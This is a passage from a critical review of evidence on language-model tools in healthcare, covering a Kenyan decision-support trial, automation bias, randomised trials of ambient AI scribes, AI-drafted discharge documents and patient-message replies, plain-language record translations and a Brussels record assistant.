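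The trial might also have missed some benefits. Michigan Public (2026) describes a clinical officer, Njeri, who heard a whooshing sound in an infant's chest and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. She credits AI Consult and says that on any other day she would have sent the child home. Nobody can know whether that is true, but if she had sent him home, he might well have seemed fine two weeks later, and the trial would have recorded no treatment failure.

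### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it properly. Researchers measure it by observing how wrong advice affects people's decisions.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* compared doctors who received some erroneous recommendations with doctors who received error-free ones. All had training in AI and could choose whether to consult the model. In a newsletter, Patel reports that accuracy was 84.9% with error-free advice and about 14 points lower with flawed advice. Because both groups had AI advice, the drop is an effect of the errors, not of exposure to AI as Patel describes it. It doesn't show that doctors did worse than they would have done alone. A simulation with 223 health professionals, cited in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, did make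 that comparison and found that wrong advice lowered accuracy below the unaided level.

The study of CORA suggests that citations are an imperfect safeguard. In 48 decisions, the doctor was right at first and CORA was wrong. Doctors kept their correct answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought none of the cited sources supported CORA, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did. These numbers are small, and the doctors judged the citations themselves, so those who already found CORA's answer convincing may have been more likely to say its sources supported it. Overall, CORA's advice still helped much more often than it hurt, with doctors correcting 110 wrong answers and abandoning 23 right ones.

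Doctors who agree with wrong advice may be showing automation bias, or they may have made the same mistake unaided. To help distinguish these, Cusacovich and colleagues also generated suggestions in consultations where doctors couldn't see them. When the assistant's leading suggestion was wrong, the doctors' first diagnosis matched it in 55.8% of consultations with the suggestion on screen and 38.8% with it hidden. The 17-point gap may reflect overreliance, but it was not statistically significant.

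Evidence from real care is scarce but less alarming. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial, tested whether doctors had copied a chatbot's assessments into their notes. A program trained to tell apart the notes of doctors with and without the chatbot did little better than chance. Widespread copying is therefore unlikely, but the test would have missed a few copied errors among many notes. The result also means that the chatbot did not detectably improve the doctors' decisions.

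In Kenya, officers more often ignored good advice than followed bad advice. Warning hospital staff only about trusting the software too much would not address this problem. A panel reviewed 1,000 of AI Consult's red alerts and rated the advice as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 91.8% of cases, and as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 4.2%. Officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel considered the officer's response justified in only 28.4%.

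### Does accuracy justify wide use?

Supporters of faster adoption argue that models are already good enough to help and that health services are too slow to use them. OpenAI calls this the "model-implementation gap" and says frontier models often outperform experts at diagnostic reasoning. OpenAI sells the models and gave Penda computing credits, but the argument is persuasive where trained staff are scarce. Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 doctors per 1,000 people, compared with 3.9 in the mostly rich countries of the OECD. AI Consult cost about four cents per patient in model fees, and spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents. However, Agweyu and colleagues had not planned that analysis and did not count the cost of building and running the system. Missed diagnoses harm patients now, so waiting for perfect evidence can also harm them.

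Chen and colleagues want larger prospective trials before clinical adoption. Even accurate advice can fail to help if nobody follows it, and following it can raise costs. Across 200 cases, the tests and referrals that models recommended cost 3.2 times as much as those doctors chose (Cheng En Xi, 2026, *Care recommendations by large language models were associated with higher healthcare costs*). Rare harms are also a concern, since a trial with 33 serious adverse events can't rule out a small increase in deaths.

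Human review is the weak point in the case for quick adoption. If doctors reliably caught bad advice, a model would only need to be right more often than wrong. In the CORA study, doctors kept their correct answer in 31 of the 48 cases where CORA contradicted it, and doctors at the end of a long shift might do worse.

Requiring every tool to improve survival or reduce hospital admissions is also unrealistic. Simulations based on the Kenyan results suggest that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest change in those outcomes, and newer models would have replaced the one tested by the time it ended. Newer models should give better advice, but that alone would not fix the problem in Kenya, where most of the red alerts were already sound and officers fully followed fewer than one in five.

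Trials can instead measure decisions that directly affect patients, such as wrong prescriptions and missed referrals, which are more common than deaths. Ratings of the notes are not enough. By that measure alone, the Kenyan trial by Agweyu and colleagues would have been a clear success, but neither prescribing nor treatment failure clearly improved.

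## Randomised trials of drafted notes and discharge documents

Software that drafts notes is much easier to test in a randomised trial than AI Consult, which required researchers to phone thousands of people in Kenya to find out whether it helped patients. Several randomised trials have now tested ambient scribes, although they mostly measured clinicians' time and well-being.

### Why drafting suits a randomised trial

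Researchers can assign a scribe to individual clinicians, or a drafting tool to individual visits, without reorganising a hospital. The main outcomes are quick to measure because the record system already logs the time clinicians spend on notes and a burnout questionnaire takes a few minutes, so a trial can finish in two months. Each clinician contributes hundreds of notes and can answer the same questions several times, so the sample can be small. A trial at the University of Wisconsin needed only 66 practitioners.

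*A Novel Playbook for Pragmatic Trial Operations* explains that the study qualified for a faster ethics review, as posing no more than minimal risk, because the Wisconsin hospitals had already bought licences to use the software routinely. The hospitals could not give it to everyone at once, so the researchers randomised the order in which clinicians received it.

Drafting these documents is labelled low-risk partly because a clinician must approve each draft before it enters the record, which protects patients if the clinician notices the errors.

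### From audio to a signed note

An AI scribe typically runs on a phone in the consulting room and records the conversation with the patient's consent. Speech recognition filters out background noise and produces a transcript, which an LLM condenses into a structured note. The clinician reviews and approves the draft before it goes into the record, as UChicago Medicine's *Studies suggest ambient AI saves time, reduces burnout and fosters patient connection* describes.

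Suppose an LLM drafts a GP's note from a recording of the visit. If the patient mentions that amoxicillin once gave her a rash, the speech recognition could get the drug's name wrong, or the LLM could leave the remark out as small talk. If the GP then listens to her chest, finds it clear and says nothing aloud, the recording won't include that finding, so the GP has to add it to the note.

Most early research did not reach clinical use. Kerimoğlu, Notermans and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Digital Scribes*, searched four databases in February 2025 and found 16 studies of scribes that combine speech recognition with an LLM. They graded each on a healthcare version of NASA's technology readiness scale, which runs from basic research at level 1 to routine use at level 9. Ten studies described proposals or prototypes (levels 2 to 4), two validated a model on real data (level 5), one tested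 a scribe in real time (level 6), and three used one in the clinical workflow (level 7).

The four studies in live care relied mainly on surveys and interviews. None of the 16 studies used a published validation framework or included patients' views. A high readiness level shows how close a product is to routine use, not how well it works. Kerimoğlu and colleagues also define clinical validation loosely enough to include tests on recordings of real consultations, even if no clinician used the output. Their search ended about nine months before the first randomised trials appeared in journals.

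### Two products against usual documentation

Lukac, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, randomly assigned 238 outpatient doctors at UCLA Health in California to use Microsoft's DAX Copilot, a rival scribe called Nabla, or their usual way of writing notes. The doctors came from 14 specialties, and the trial ran from November 2024 to January 2025. The table gives each scribe's effect relative to the control group.

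| Outcome (95% interval) | DAX | Nabla |
|---|---|---|
| Time writing each note | −1.7% (−9.4 to +5.9) | −9.5% (−17.2 to −1.8) |
| Mini-Z, 10 to 50 (higher means less burnout and stress) | +2.83 (+1.28 to +4.37) | +2.69 (+1.14 to +4.23) |
| Task load, 0 to 400 | −39.9 (−71.9 to −7.9) | −31.7 (−63.8 to +0.4) |
| Work exhaustion, 0 to 4 | −0.32 (−0.55 to −0.08) | −0.23 (−0.46 to +0.01) |

In the Nabla group, the average time per note fell by 41 seconds, from 4 minutes 30 seconds to 3 minutes 49 seconds, according to UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time*. It fell by 18 seconds in the control group, which had no scribe, so a before-and-after study without a control group would have wrongly attributed the full 15% reduction to Nabla.

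The net saving of 23 seconds per note comes to less than eight minutes a day for a doctor who writes 20 notes. Doctors used Nabla in only 29.5% of their visits and DAX in 33.5%. If the whole saving came from the visits with Nabla, it would be about 78 seconds per visit. Doctors who used Nabla more might save more time, but doctors probably chose the visits that suited it best, so using it on every visit might not save 78 seconds each time.

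The trial offers only weak grounds for buying Nabla instead of DAX. Its preprint, *A Randomized-Clinical Trial of Two Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes*, reports a direct comparison that favours Nabla by 7.8%, but the interval runs from 0.1% to 15.5%.

Doctors with DAX did not clearly save time, yet their survey scores improved at least as much as those of doctors with Nabla. The improvement may come from something other than saved time, such as not having to type while a patient talks. But the doctors knew which group they were in, and they had volunteered through departmental emails and referrals from their managers. Enthusiasm in the scribe groups, or disappointment in the control group, could have affected their answers. Lukac and colleagues want larger trials at several centres to confirm the well-being results.

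Doctors reported that clinically significant inaccuracies occurred "occasionally", with average ratings of 2.7 for DAX and 2.8 for Nabla on a five-point scale. The most common inaccuracies were omissions and wrong pronouns. These ratings can't include errors the doctors missed.

### The Wisconsin trial

*A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* (Afshar and Baumann, 2026) reports a trial of a third product, Abridge, with 48 doctors and 18 nurse practitioners and physician assistants. All 66 began without the scribe and were randomly assigned to three groups, which received it at six-week intervals. This stepped-wedge design lets researchers compare each practitioner's scores with the scribe to their earlier scores, and use the people still waiting to estimate what would have changed anyway.

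Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial* reports that a combined measure of exhaustion and disengagement from other people fell by 0.44 points on a five-point scale (95% interval 0.25 to 0.62). The share of practitioners with high work exhaustion fell from 56.1% to 35.4%. Professional fulfilment rose by 0.14 points (interval 0.004 to 0.28). That increase would ordinarily be barely significant, but it missed the stricter threshold the researchers had set by splitting their 5% threshold between the two main outcomes.

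Practitioners spent about 22 fewer minutes a day on notes (0.36 hours), and this result held when the researchers removed extreme values. Work outside working hours seemed to fall by half an hour a day, but without the top 3% of observations the estimate shrank to about 11 minutes (0.19 hours) and was no longer statistically significant.

Heavier use may explain why the saving was larger than at UCLA. Median use of the scribe was 71% of visits, more than twice the share in either UCLA group. The Wisconsin researchers recruited only people who were willing to use the technology and saw at least 20 patients a week, so a hospital that gives a scribe to everyone will probably see a smaller saving.

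Consultant360 says the time saving came "without loss of note quality", which goes further than the evidence. An LLM scored the 7,966 sampled notes. Mean accuracy was 4.44 out of 5, but the standard deviation of 0.93 suggests that some notes scored much lower. Afshar and Baumann also give no separate quality scores for notes written without the scribe, which would be needed to show that quality didn't fall.

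The vendor could change the software at any time without telling the hospital. To catch this, the researchers checked documentation measures over rolling two-week periods for sudden shifts. They found none, but any trial of a commercial scribe may be testing several versions of the same product.

### How the savings compare with other studies

In *Artificial Intelligence and Clinician Burnout in the United States*, Sucharitrak (2026) counts three randomised trials of scribes up to June 2026. The third compared two tools by having participants switch between them, and also found less burnout and shorter note times.

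Time savings are much larger in simulations. In *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation*, primary care providers spent 69.1% less time on documentation with a scribe, about seven times the proportional saving with Nabla. Part of the difference is probably because UCLA's doctors didn't use the scribe in most visits, and their average includes those visits.

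Larger studies of real clinics report results closer to those of the trials. The Medical Republic's *Not much time saved by AI scribes, large study finds* reports a comparison of 1,809 clinicians who adopted an AI scribe with 6,772 who did not. Adopters spent 16 fewer minutes on documentation per eight-hour day. Only 577 of them were known to use the scribe for at least half of their notes.

The burnout figures need more caution. In *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout*, the share of clinicians with burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8% after 30 days, but the study had no control group, so it is unclear how much of the drop was due to the scribe. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, a meta-analysis, found that the range of effects expected in a new setting includes no improvement in burnout. It rates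 the evidence for time savings as low certainty and notes that most of the research covers two products, Abridge and DAX.

Computer logs are an imperfect measure of working time, because a note can stay open while the doctor does something else. Tan (2026), in *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients*, avoided this problem by having trained observers time nine clinicians through 169 consultations at a Singapore hospital. With the scribe, documentation time fell from 5.3 to 4.5 minutes per patient, and the share of the consultation with eye contact rose from 69.6% to 77.1%. Total time per patient fell only slightly, from 13.7 to 13.2 minutes, and the difference could easily be due to chance. A scribe may therefore not allow a hospital to fit in more appointments, even if its patients and doctors prefer the consultations.

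The right comparison also depends on what the AI scribe replaces. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* cites a programme at two emergency departments where human scribes cut documentation time by 36%. Since the Wisconsin trial, the number of practitioners there using virtual scribes has fallen from 250 to 35, which Afshar and Baumann say reduced costs by $4.4 million. For practitioners who had virtual scribes, a trial against ordinary typing doesn't show whether the AI scribe is faster or produces better notes than the scribes it replaced.

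### Errors that doctors caught and missed

A trial in a paediatric emergency department gives the most direct evidence on what happens to errors before a clinician signs. *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) summarises the results of the trial, whose preprint dates from October 2026. Researchers randomly assigned 153 children who were going home to have either a conventional discharge document, which staff assembled from templates, or one that an open-weight LLM running on the hospital's own computers drafted for the doctor to edit.

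The analysis covered 117 children, 59 with conventional documents and 58 with LLM drafts. The main outcome was how well the family's understanding at follow-up matched the record, and the difference between the groups was −0.01 (95% interval −0.12 to 0.10). The drafts gave families no detectable benefit. Nearly a quarter of the children were missing from the analysis, which could have hidden a difference if the families who understood least were the hardest to follow up.

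The drafts contained two kinds of error that doctors handled very differently.

| Error in the draft | Number | Corrected by doctors | Left in the document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition that the record did not support | 22 | 18 (82%) | 4 |
| Abbreviation expanded wrongly | 22 | 6 (27%) | 16 |

With only 22 errors of each kind, the true rates are uncertain. Doctors might catch from about 60% to 95% of unsupported additions and 11% to 50% of wrong expansions. But those ranges don't overlap, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap.

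A plausible reason is that an invented fact stands out to a doctor who has just treated the child, while a wrong expansion often reads like something the doctor might have written. Suppose a draft expands "Sats 94% on RA" in Ruth Doyle's admission note to "oxygen saturation 94%, with rheumatoid arthritis". She does have rheumatoid arthritis, so nothing looks false, but the GP no longer learns that she was breathing room air, without extra oxygen. The hospital doctor would have to check the original line to notice the error, and much of the reason for using a draft is to avoid that work.

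The doctors edited 48 of the 58 drafts, so they were not simply signing whatever appeared on the screen. Reminders to read carefully would probably not have fixed the problem, and a hospital that monitored only how often its doctors made changes would have found the figures reassuring. Yesil argues that hospitals should instead compare unedited drafts with the signed versions and count the errors that remain. They could also make this kind of mistake easier to see, for instance by leaving abbreviations as written or showing the original beside each expansion.

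A doctor's signature still provides some protection, since doctors removed most of the unsupported additions. Reviewers judged none of the discrepancies in the 117 final records for doctors to be seriously consequential, although a sample this small can't rule out an occasional serious error. Wrong expansions may often be harmless. The hospital's usual documents presumably contain mistakes too, and a drafting tool only has to do better than those documents to be worth using.

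It is uncertain how far these results apply to ambient scribes. A doctor who checks a scribe's note straight after a visit has just heard the whole conversation and might spot a wrong expansion more easily, but a doctor who signs 20 notes in the evening remembers less of each visit. The UCLA doctors' ratings of inaccuracies probably understate the problem, because if they missed errors as the paediatric doctors did, they could not have reported those errors in the survey.

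### Later care, harm and billing

Doctors at UCLA used an AI scribe in roughly 15,000 visits, and the trial recorded one mild adverse event. This makes frequent, obvious harm unlikely, but a two-month trial would not detect harm to a patient who receives amoxicillin the next year because a signed note left out her rash, especially if she receives it at another clinic. Copying can then spread the error to later notes. *The Promise of Ambient AI Technology in Medical Education* lists the health effects of omissions and false additions among the questions that still need research, along with how well scribes handle different accents. The Wisconsin trial provides little evidence about language, since 98.1% of its visits were with patients who preferred English.

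Saving time for one person can also create work for another. A quality improvement study summarised by Wong (2026), in *AI scribe use associated with reduced documentation time but longer clinical notes*, found a modest time saving for the clinicians who wrote the notes, but the notes were longer, so whoever sees the patient next has more to read. Sucharitrak argues that AI tends to move work from writing to checking, and possibly from doctors to nurses and assistants. Doctors may not keep the time they save, either. In one of the studies that Kerimoğlu and colleagues reviewed, 12 doctors said that higher expectations of output had cancelled out their savings.

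The Wisconsin researchers measured how well the diagnosis codes on the bill matched the note. In a sample of 6,110 notes, the score was 6.87 out of 10 for notes written with the scribe and 5.94 for the others. A better match could reduce both overcoding and undercoding, but it doesn't show whether bills went up, because a fuller draft can lead to a higher bill whose codes still match the note. The Wisconsin practitioners also chose when to turn the scribe on, so the two sets of notes may have come from different kinds of visit. A trial could settle the question by comparing total charges between the randomised groups and having coders check whether the records justify any increase.

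## Messages and explanations for patients

The paediatric trial of drafted discharge documents tested whether families understood them and found no benefit. Few studies of text for patients test understanding. In most, clinicians judge the text and no patient reads it.

Language models are used to write text for patients in two ways. They draft clinicians' replies to messages sent through a patient portal, the website or app where patients see their records and write to the clinic. They also rewrite parts of the record, such as discharge summaries or scan reports, in plain language. A reply usually adds advice that isn't in the record, so a clinician has to take responsibility for it, while a plain-language version should add none.

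### From incoming message to sent reply

The University of Wisconsin's health system turned on LLM-drafted replies to patient messages for 27 doctors in April 2023. *Prompt engineering with a large language model to assist providers* (Afshar, Gao and colleagues, 2024) describes how the software works inside Epic, the hospital's record system.

Suppose a patient writes that her cough has gone and asks whether she can stop the antibiotic. The software sorts her message into one of four categories set by Epic (general, test results, medication or paperwork), each with its own prompt. It fills in the medication prompt with her message, age, listed allergies and medicines, and most recent clinical note, and sends it to GPT-4. Her doctor sees the message and the draft together, and can edit the draft or write a reply from scratch. The patient receives nothing until the doctor sends it. The hospital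 tells patients that AI may help to draft replies, but it does not label individual messages.

As with decision support, the quality of the draft is limited by what the model receives from the record. For example, Ruth Doyle might ask for a different antibiotic because doxycycline upset her stomach. If GPT-4 receives only her latest note, and that note is from a diabetes check-up, the information it uses won't include her rash from amoxicillin.

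After four months, the Wisconsin team tried to improve the prompt. They had ChatGPT paraphrase it 20 times, kept the five versions whose wording was most predictable to the model, and added sample replies. They then chose the version whose output was most similar to reference replies written by experts, with a score of 99.1 out of 100. In the clinics, doctors gave a thumbs-down to 8.2% of drafts after the change, compared with 12.0% before it. But the share of drafts they used also fell, from 20% (778 of 3,882) to 15% (549 of 3,723). Afshar and colleagues suggest that the doctors had already made up their minds about the tool. The new prompt also told GPT-4 that it was a primary care provider, although some of the doctors worked in dermatology, oncology or psychiatry.

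### How often clinicians use the drafts

Over both periods, the Wisconsin doctors used 17.5% of the drafts. They edited nearly half of those so heavily that the final message counted as "different" on the study's measure. They sent only 2.6% of all drafts with little or no change. When 17 nurses joined and staff received more training, use rose to 35.8%. Nurses may get more routine questions, which could explain the rise, but the study's data don't separate the effect of adding nurses from that of the training.

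Rates from other hospitals are hard to compare because each study counts use differently. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* (Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues, 2025) covers 919 replies that 100 clinicians at the university hospital in Groningen sent in 2024. The clinicians started from the draft in 58% of replies, which seems far higher than in Wisconsin. But in more than half of those cases, less than 10% of the wording matched the draft, so clinicians made real use of the drafts in about a quarter of replies (227 of 919).

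In New York, *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) reports that 75 staff used AI-drafted replies at a rate of 19.4%. The study covered more than 55,000 messages, according to NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings*. The software drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that nobody answered. If the 19.4% were a share of all messages, almost every reply would have used a draft, so it is presumably a share of the replies. In that case, only about 4% of the drafts were used in replies to patients, and staff may have spent time reading some of the others.

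### Reading time, writing time and workload

The first studies of AI-drafted replies to patient messages, in 2024, found no time savings. In a pilot by Garcia and colleagues, 162 clinicians used an average of 20% of the drafts, and their reading and writing times did not change. Tai-Seale and colleagues (2024) compared doctors who had access to drafts with a control group in *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication*. Access was associated with longer reading times and longer replies, but no change in the time spent replying.

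The Groningen study suggests where the time goes. The figures below are medians, so the first two columns do not add up to the third.

| How the clinician replied | Before starting the reply | Writing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| From a blank page | 34 s | 88 s | 157 s |
| From the draft, under 10% match | 54 s | 100 s | 171 s |
| From the draft, at least 10% match | 53 s | 74 s | 153 s |

Clinicians who kept a useful part of the model's draft spent 14 fewer seconds writing but took 19 seconds longer to begin, probably because they were reading the draft. The four-second difference in total time could easily be due to chance. Their replies were longer (54 words compared with 34), so they may have given patients more information for the same effort.

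This comparison could still overstate the software's benefit. Clinicians chose when to use a draft and may have used drafts for easier questions. Those who wrote from scratch also had the draft on their screens, so the time recorded for their replies includes any time they spent reading and rejecting it. Comparing clinicians who have drafts with clinicians who have none would avoid this problem. When Tai-Seale and colleagues did this, they found that reading time was longer with drafts.

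The New York study found that staff answered messages 6.76% faster with drafts, although they needed slightly more steps in the inbox. The study was observational, so staff may have used drafts for messages that were quicker to answer anyway.

Clinicians often feel that drafts help even when they save no measurable time. Garcia and colleagues found lower scores for task load and work exhaustion during their pilot, but they compared the same clinicians before and after, without a control group. The Wisconsin and Groningen teams did not measure workload. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covered 35 studies of drafted replies published from 2023 to 2025. It found low use in live pilots and inconsistent time savings, though many clinicians thought their burden had fallen. Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues suggest that a draft might make it less tiring to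 start a reply, but a randomised comparison would be needed to confirm this.

### Drafts that give an answer where a clinician would ask a question

In *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026) examined why clinicians change so much of the drafts. They compared drafts with clinicians' own replies to the same messages, and used a trained model to count the sentences a clinician would have to add or delete. The best commercial set-up, Gemini 2.5 Pro with a prompt describing what good replies contain, covered 43% of the clinician's reply, but only 20% of its own text was worth keeping. The researchers estimate that the best models would reduce editing by 25% to 26%.

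That result is better than it sounds, because a reply written by another clinician would have reduced editing by only 24%. Much of the editing must therefore reflect personal preference, and a heavily edited draft isn't necessarily a bad one. The study also didn't measure how long clinicians took, so it does not establish the claim in the title of Dartmouth's press release, *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026).

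The content of the drafts is more worrying than the amount of editing. The table shows the share of replies that contained each element. The three models were small, open models given minimal instructions.

| Element of the reply | Clinicians | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Question about symptoms | 36% | 2% |
| Question about medicines | 30% | 5% |
| Medical assessment | 34% | 89% |
| Treatment plan | 19% | 82% |

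If a patient asks about stopping her antibiotic, a clinician might first ask how many tablets are left and whether she still has a fever. Language models would usually tell her what to do without asking. This difference is probably smaller in ordinary practice, because clinicians wrote many of the comparison replies for the study, following guidance that encouraged such questions. Prompting raised the share of drafts with a symptom question to 26%. But *Use of a Medical Communication Framework*, a 2025 analysis of drafts in primary care, also lists asking follow-up questions among the drafts' main weaknesses.

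Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues say that the Groningen tool falls outside European medical device rules because it offers no clinical decision support. Yet in their published example, a patient with a recent norovirus infection asked when to send a stool sample, and the draft recommended waiting until three weeks after the symptoms. The clinician changed this to four weeks and added what would happen if the result was high.

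Better software may reduce these problems. In *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (2026), clinicians rated replies to 51 stored messages and preferred those from two systems run by the hospital to Epic's drafts. The advantage was largest for completeness and empathy and smaller for correctness. Raters still had occasional concerns about the clinical recommendations. They expected to edit the hospital systems' drafts less than Epic's, but nobody has yet measured whether they would.

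### Errors planted in drafts

Biro and colleagues (2025) used a simulation to test whether 20 primary care doctors would catch errors in AI-drafted replies. Each doctor answered 18 patient messages with the help of drafts. Four drafts contained a planted error, either a factual mistake or a potentially harmful omission, according to epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025).

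PCMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that doctors often missed errors in AI-generated drafts. For each of the four errors, 13 to 15 of the 20 doctors failed to correct it properly, and 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts went out unedited. On average, a doctor missed two-thirds of the errors, and only one doctor dealt with all four. Even so, 90% of the doctors agreed that the drafts were trustworthy.

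The simulation did not include doctors who wrote their own replies, and they too can forget a warning, so it can't show whether drafts lead to more errors overall. The doctors were not replying to real patients, which may have made them less careful, although people who know they are in a study often take more care than usual. Because the researchers planted only four errors, the two-thirds figure depends heavily on which ones they chose. The result is still strong evidence that a doctor's approval of a reply, or good opinion of the software, does not prove the reply is safe.

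*A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2024 study in which six radiation oncologists judged that about 7% of GPT-4's unedited replies to 100 invented cancer messages posed a risk of severe harm or death. Cancer patients' questions are riskier than most, and newer models may do better, but a clinic that sends hundreds of replies a week would need a much lower rate.

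### Plain-language versions of the record

Early tests of plain-language text measured the text itself. In a 2024 study reported by NYU Langone, GPT-4 rewrote 50 discharge notes, lowering the average reading level from 11th grade to 6th grade. An understandability score assigned by raters rose from 13% to 81%. Reading-grade formulas generally count only the length of words and sentences, so they would miss an error such as "take amoxicillin" in place of "avoid amoxicillin".

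Kumar, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested comprehension in patients in *A Cross-Sectional Study of GPT-4–Based Plain Language Translation of Clinical Notes*. They used GPT-4 to translate four discharge summaries from Duke's health system into plain language. The summaries were for pneumonia, heart failure, stroke and a severe complication of diabetes. Every participant read two originals and two translations, chosen at random, then answered questions about each. Despite "cross-sectional" in the title, this was a randomised experiment, so the difference in scores can be attributed to the text.

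2 Minute Medicine reports that among the 553 people who finished, scores on four multiple-choice questions rose by 1.2 points with the translation (95% interval 1.09 to 1.26). Participants' ratings of their own understanding rose by 2.4 points (2.15 to 2.71), and their confidence by 2.0 (1.82 to 2.13). The gain was greater among Black and Hispanic participants and those with less health knowledge.

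A gain of more than one question in four is large, but it applies only to the four translations tested. The researchers had tried several prompts and picked the ones that gave the most readable and comprehensive results, so the study shows what a good translation can do but gives little evidence about the average one. Nearly half of the 1,039 people who enrolled did not finish, and those who dropped out were disproportionately Black or without a bachelor's degree. Since Black participants who stayed gained more than average, the dropouts may have made the benefit look smaller.

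More importantly, the participants read about strangers. Duke Clinical Research Institute (2025) describes a standard set of eight texts, the four originals and their translations. The study therefore could not test whether patients follow their own instructions better after reading a translation, or whether they notice when it leaves out something they know about themselves, such as an allergy.

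Other studies relied on patients' opinions or found errors alongside the benefit. In *Enhancing Patient Understanding of Perianal Fistula MRI Findings Using ChatGPT*, 61 patients each saw the original scan report and a summary for a randomly assigned simple or complex case. They rated the summaries easier to understand, by 1.19 points for simple cases and 1.60 for complex ones. They trusted the two versions equally, which is reassuring only if the summaries were accurate. In a Munich trial of simplified CT reports for people with cancer, the simpler text was easier to read, but the model introduced clinically relevant errors, according to The ASCO Post.

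### Summaries before a visit

*Layperson-Friendly AI Translation of Medical Documents to Improve Doctor–Patient Communication* is a protocol for two randomised trials in German neurosurgery, each with 300 adults. One takes place before an outpatient appointment and the other at discharge after surgery. Half of the patients receive only the usual documents. For the other half, a system built on Claude 3.5 rewrites the referral letter or discharge summary in simple German, explaining medical terms and expanding abbreviations. A member of the study team checks each rewritten document for obvious errors and unsafe omissions before the patient gets it.

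In results published in November 2026, patients who received the pre-visit summaries reported better interactions with their doctors (Cheng, 2026, *Artificial intelligence-generated pre-visit summaries improved communication outcomes in neurosurgical consultations*). Redacción Médica's *¿Merece la pena usar la IA para preparar al paciente* (2026), which apparently describes the same trial, reports a modest gain in satisfaction and shorter consultations. The analysis did not include health outcomes.

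This is better evidence than a clinician's rating, because the patients had a real appointment and a reason to read the summary. But they also knew whether they had received one, and some may have rated the visit higher because the clinic had taken extra trouble. Giving a control group a standard leaflet would help to separate this effect from that of the summary itself. A hospital that sent summaries without the staff check would be using a different intervention from the one in the trial, while one that kept the check would need to subtract the time it takes from any time saved in the consultation.

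### How much the reviews say about patients

*Applications, Challenges, and Future Directions of Large Language Models* (Chang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reviews 96 studies of health care communication, found by searching four databases up to November 2025. Thirty were about transforming medical information, most often radiology reports, and 38 were about interactive uses such as answering patients' questions. Only five of the 96 were randomised trials.

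Like most scoping reviews, this one did not assess the quality of its studies, so it only weakly supports its conclusion that the technology shows great promise. Hu, Guo and colleagues did assess the quality of the 23 studies of drafted replies in their review, and judged that 11 of the 14 non-randomised studies did not have representative participants.

Clinicians' ratings do not reliably predict patients' reactions. In one study in that review, 30 lay people preferred AI replies to clinicians' replies, but their satisfaction did not always match the clinicians' ratings of information quality and empathy. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, a 2026 scoping review, found that higher empathy ratings sometimes accompanied less agreement with scientific consensus and more potential for harm.

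The Wisconsin, Groningen and New York studies measured how staff used the drafts but not whether patients found the replies helpful. A randomised trial in prostate cancer measured patients' anxiety when an AI system helped to answer their questions before surgery. The ASCO Post reports that anxiety improved, even when patients had the AI without a doctor's consultation, though the latter finding came from an exploratory analysis. The researchers still plan to identify questions that the system should not answer and send those to doctors. Because a wrong answer can also calm a patient, such trials need to check the advice as well as measure anxiety.

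## Pilots and hospital-wide use of record assistants

Record assistants answer questions about a patient's chart or draft documents from it, and several hospitals now offer one to all their doctors. Most of the evidence on these assistants comes from software logs, which record every use and let researchers study a tool already running in a hospital without setting up a trial.

### What usage data can show

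Logs show how many people try an assistant, how many use it again, which tasks they give it and how much of its text ends up in the record. Users also report faults that a test on stored notes would miss. At a Brussels hospital, for example, a doctor's complaint revealed that pathology results weren't reaching the model.

Logs don't record what would have happened without the assistant. Suppose doctors on one ward take 11 minutes to write a discharge summary in spring and 9 minutes in autumn, after the ward gets an assistant. The difference could come from the software, a new template or a run of simpler cases. In the UCLA scribe trial, note times fell even among doctors who had no scribe. Heavy use isn't proof that an assistant is reliable either. A doctor who finds it convenient may keep using it even if it leaves out an allergy in one chart in fifty, because she will rarely notice the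 omission.

### The Brussels deployment

The Cliniques universitaires Saint-Luc in Brussels built an assistant into its Epic record system, as Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel (2025) describe in *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records*. When a clinician asks a question, the program collects the patient's structured data, such as allergies and medicines, and up to 20 signed documents from the hospital's files. It passes them to Qwen3-235B, a model that runs on the hospital's own server, and lists the sources under the answer. A patient with eight years of notes probably has far more than 20 documents, so the model might never receive an older letter that is relevant to the question.

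In a one-month pilot, 28 senior doctors from nine specialties held 482 conversations with the assistant. Griot and colleagues report that 18 of them (64%) used it daily and five gave up after trying it. "Daily" can't mean every working day, because the active doctors averaged 2.32 conversations a day. At that rate, 482 conversations amount to about 208 days of use combined, or an average of at most 12 days for each of the 18.

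The hospital then opened the assistant to all its physicians, nurses and students. From May to October 2025, 1,028 people held 14,910 conversations, or about three per user per month. The paper also gives a median of one conversation per user per day, which must count only the days when a person used it. Just over half of the users (561) qualified as active every week, but the weeks are counted from each person's first conversation, so someone who first tried the assistant in the final week would qualify.

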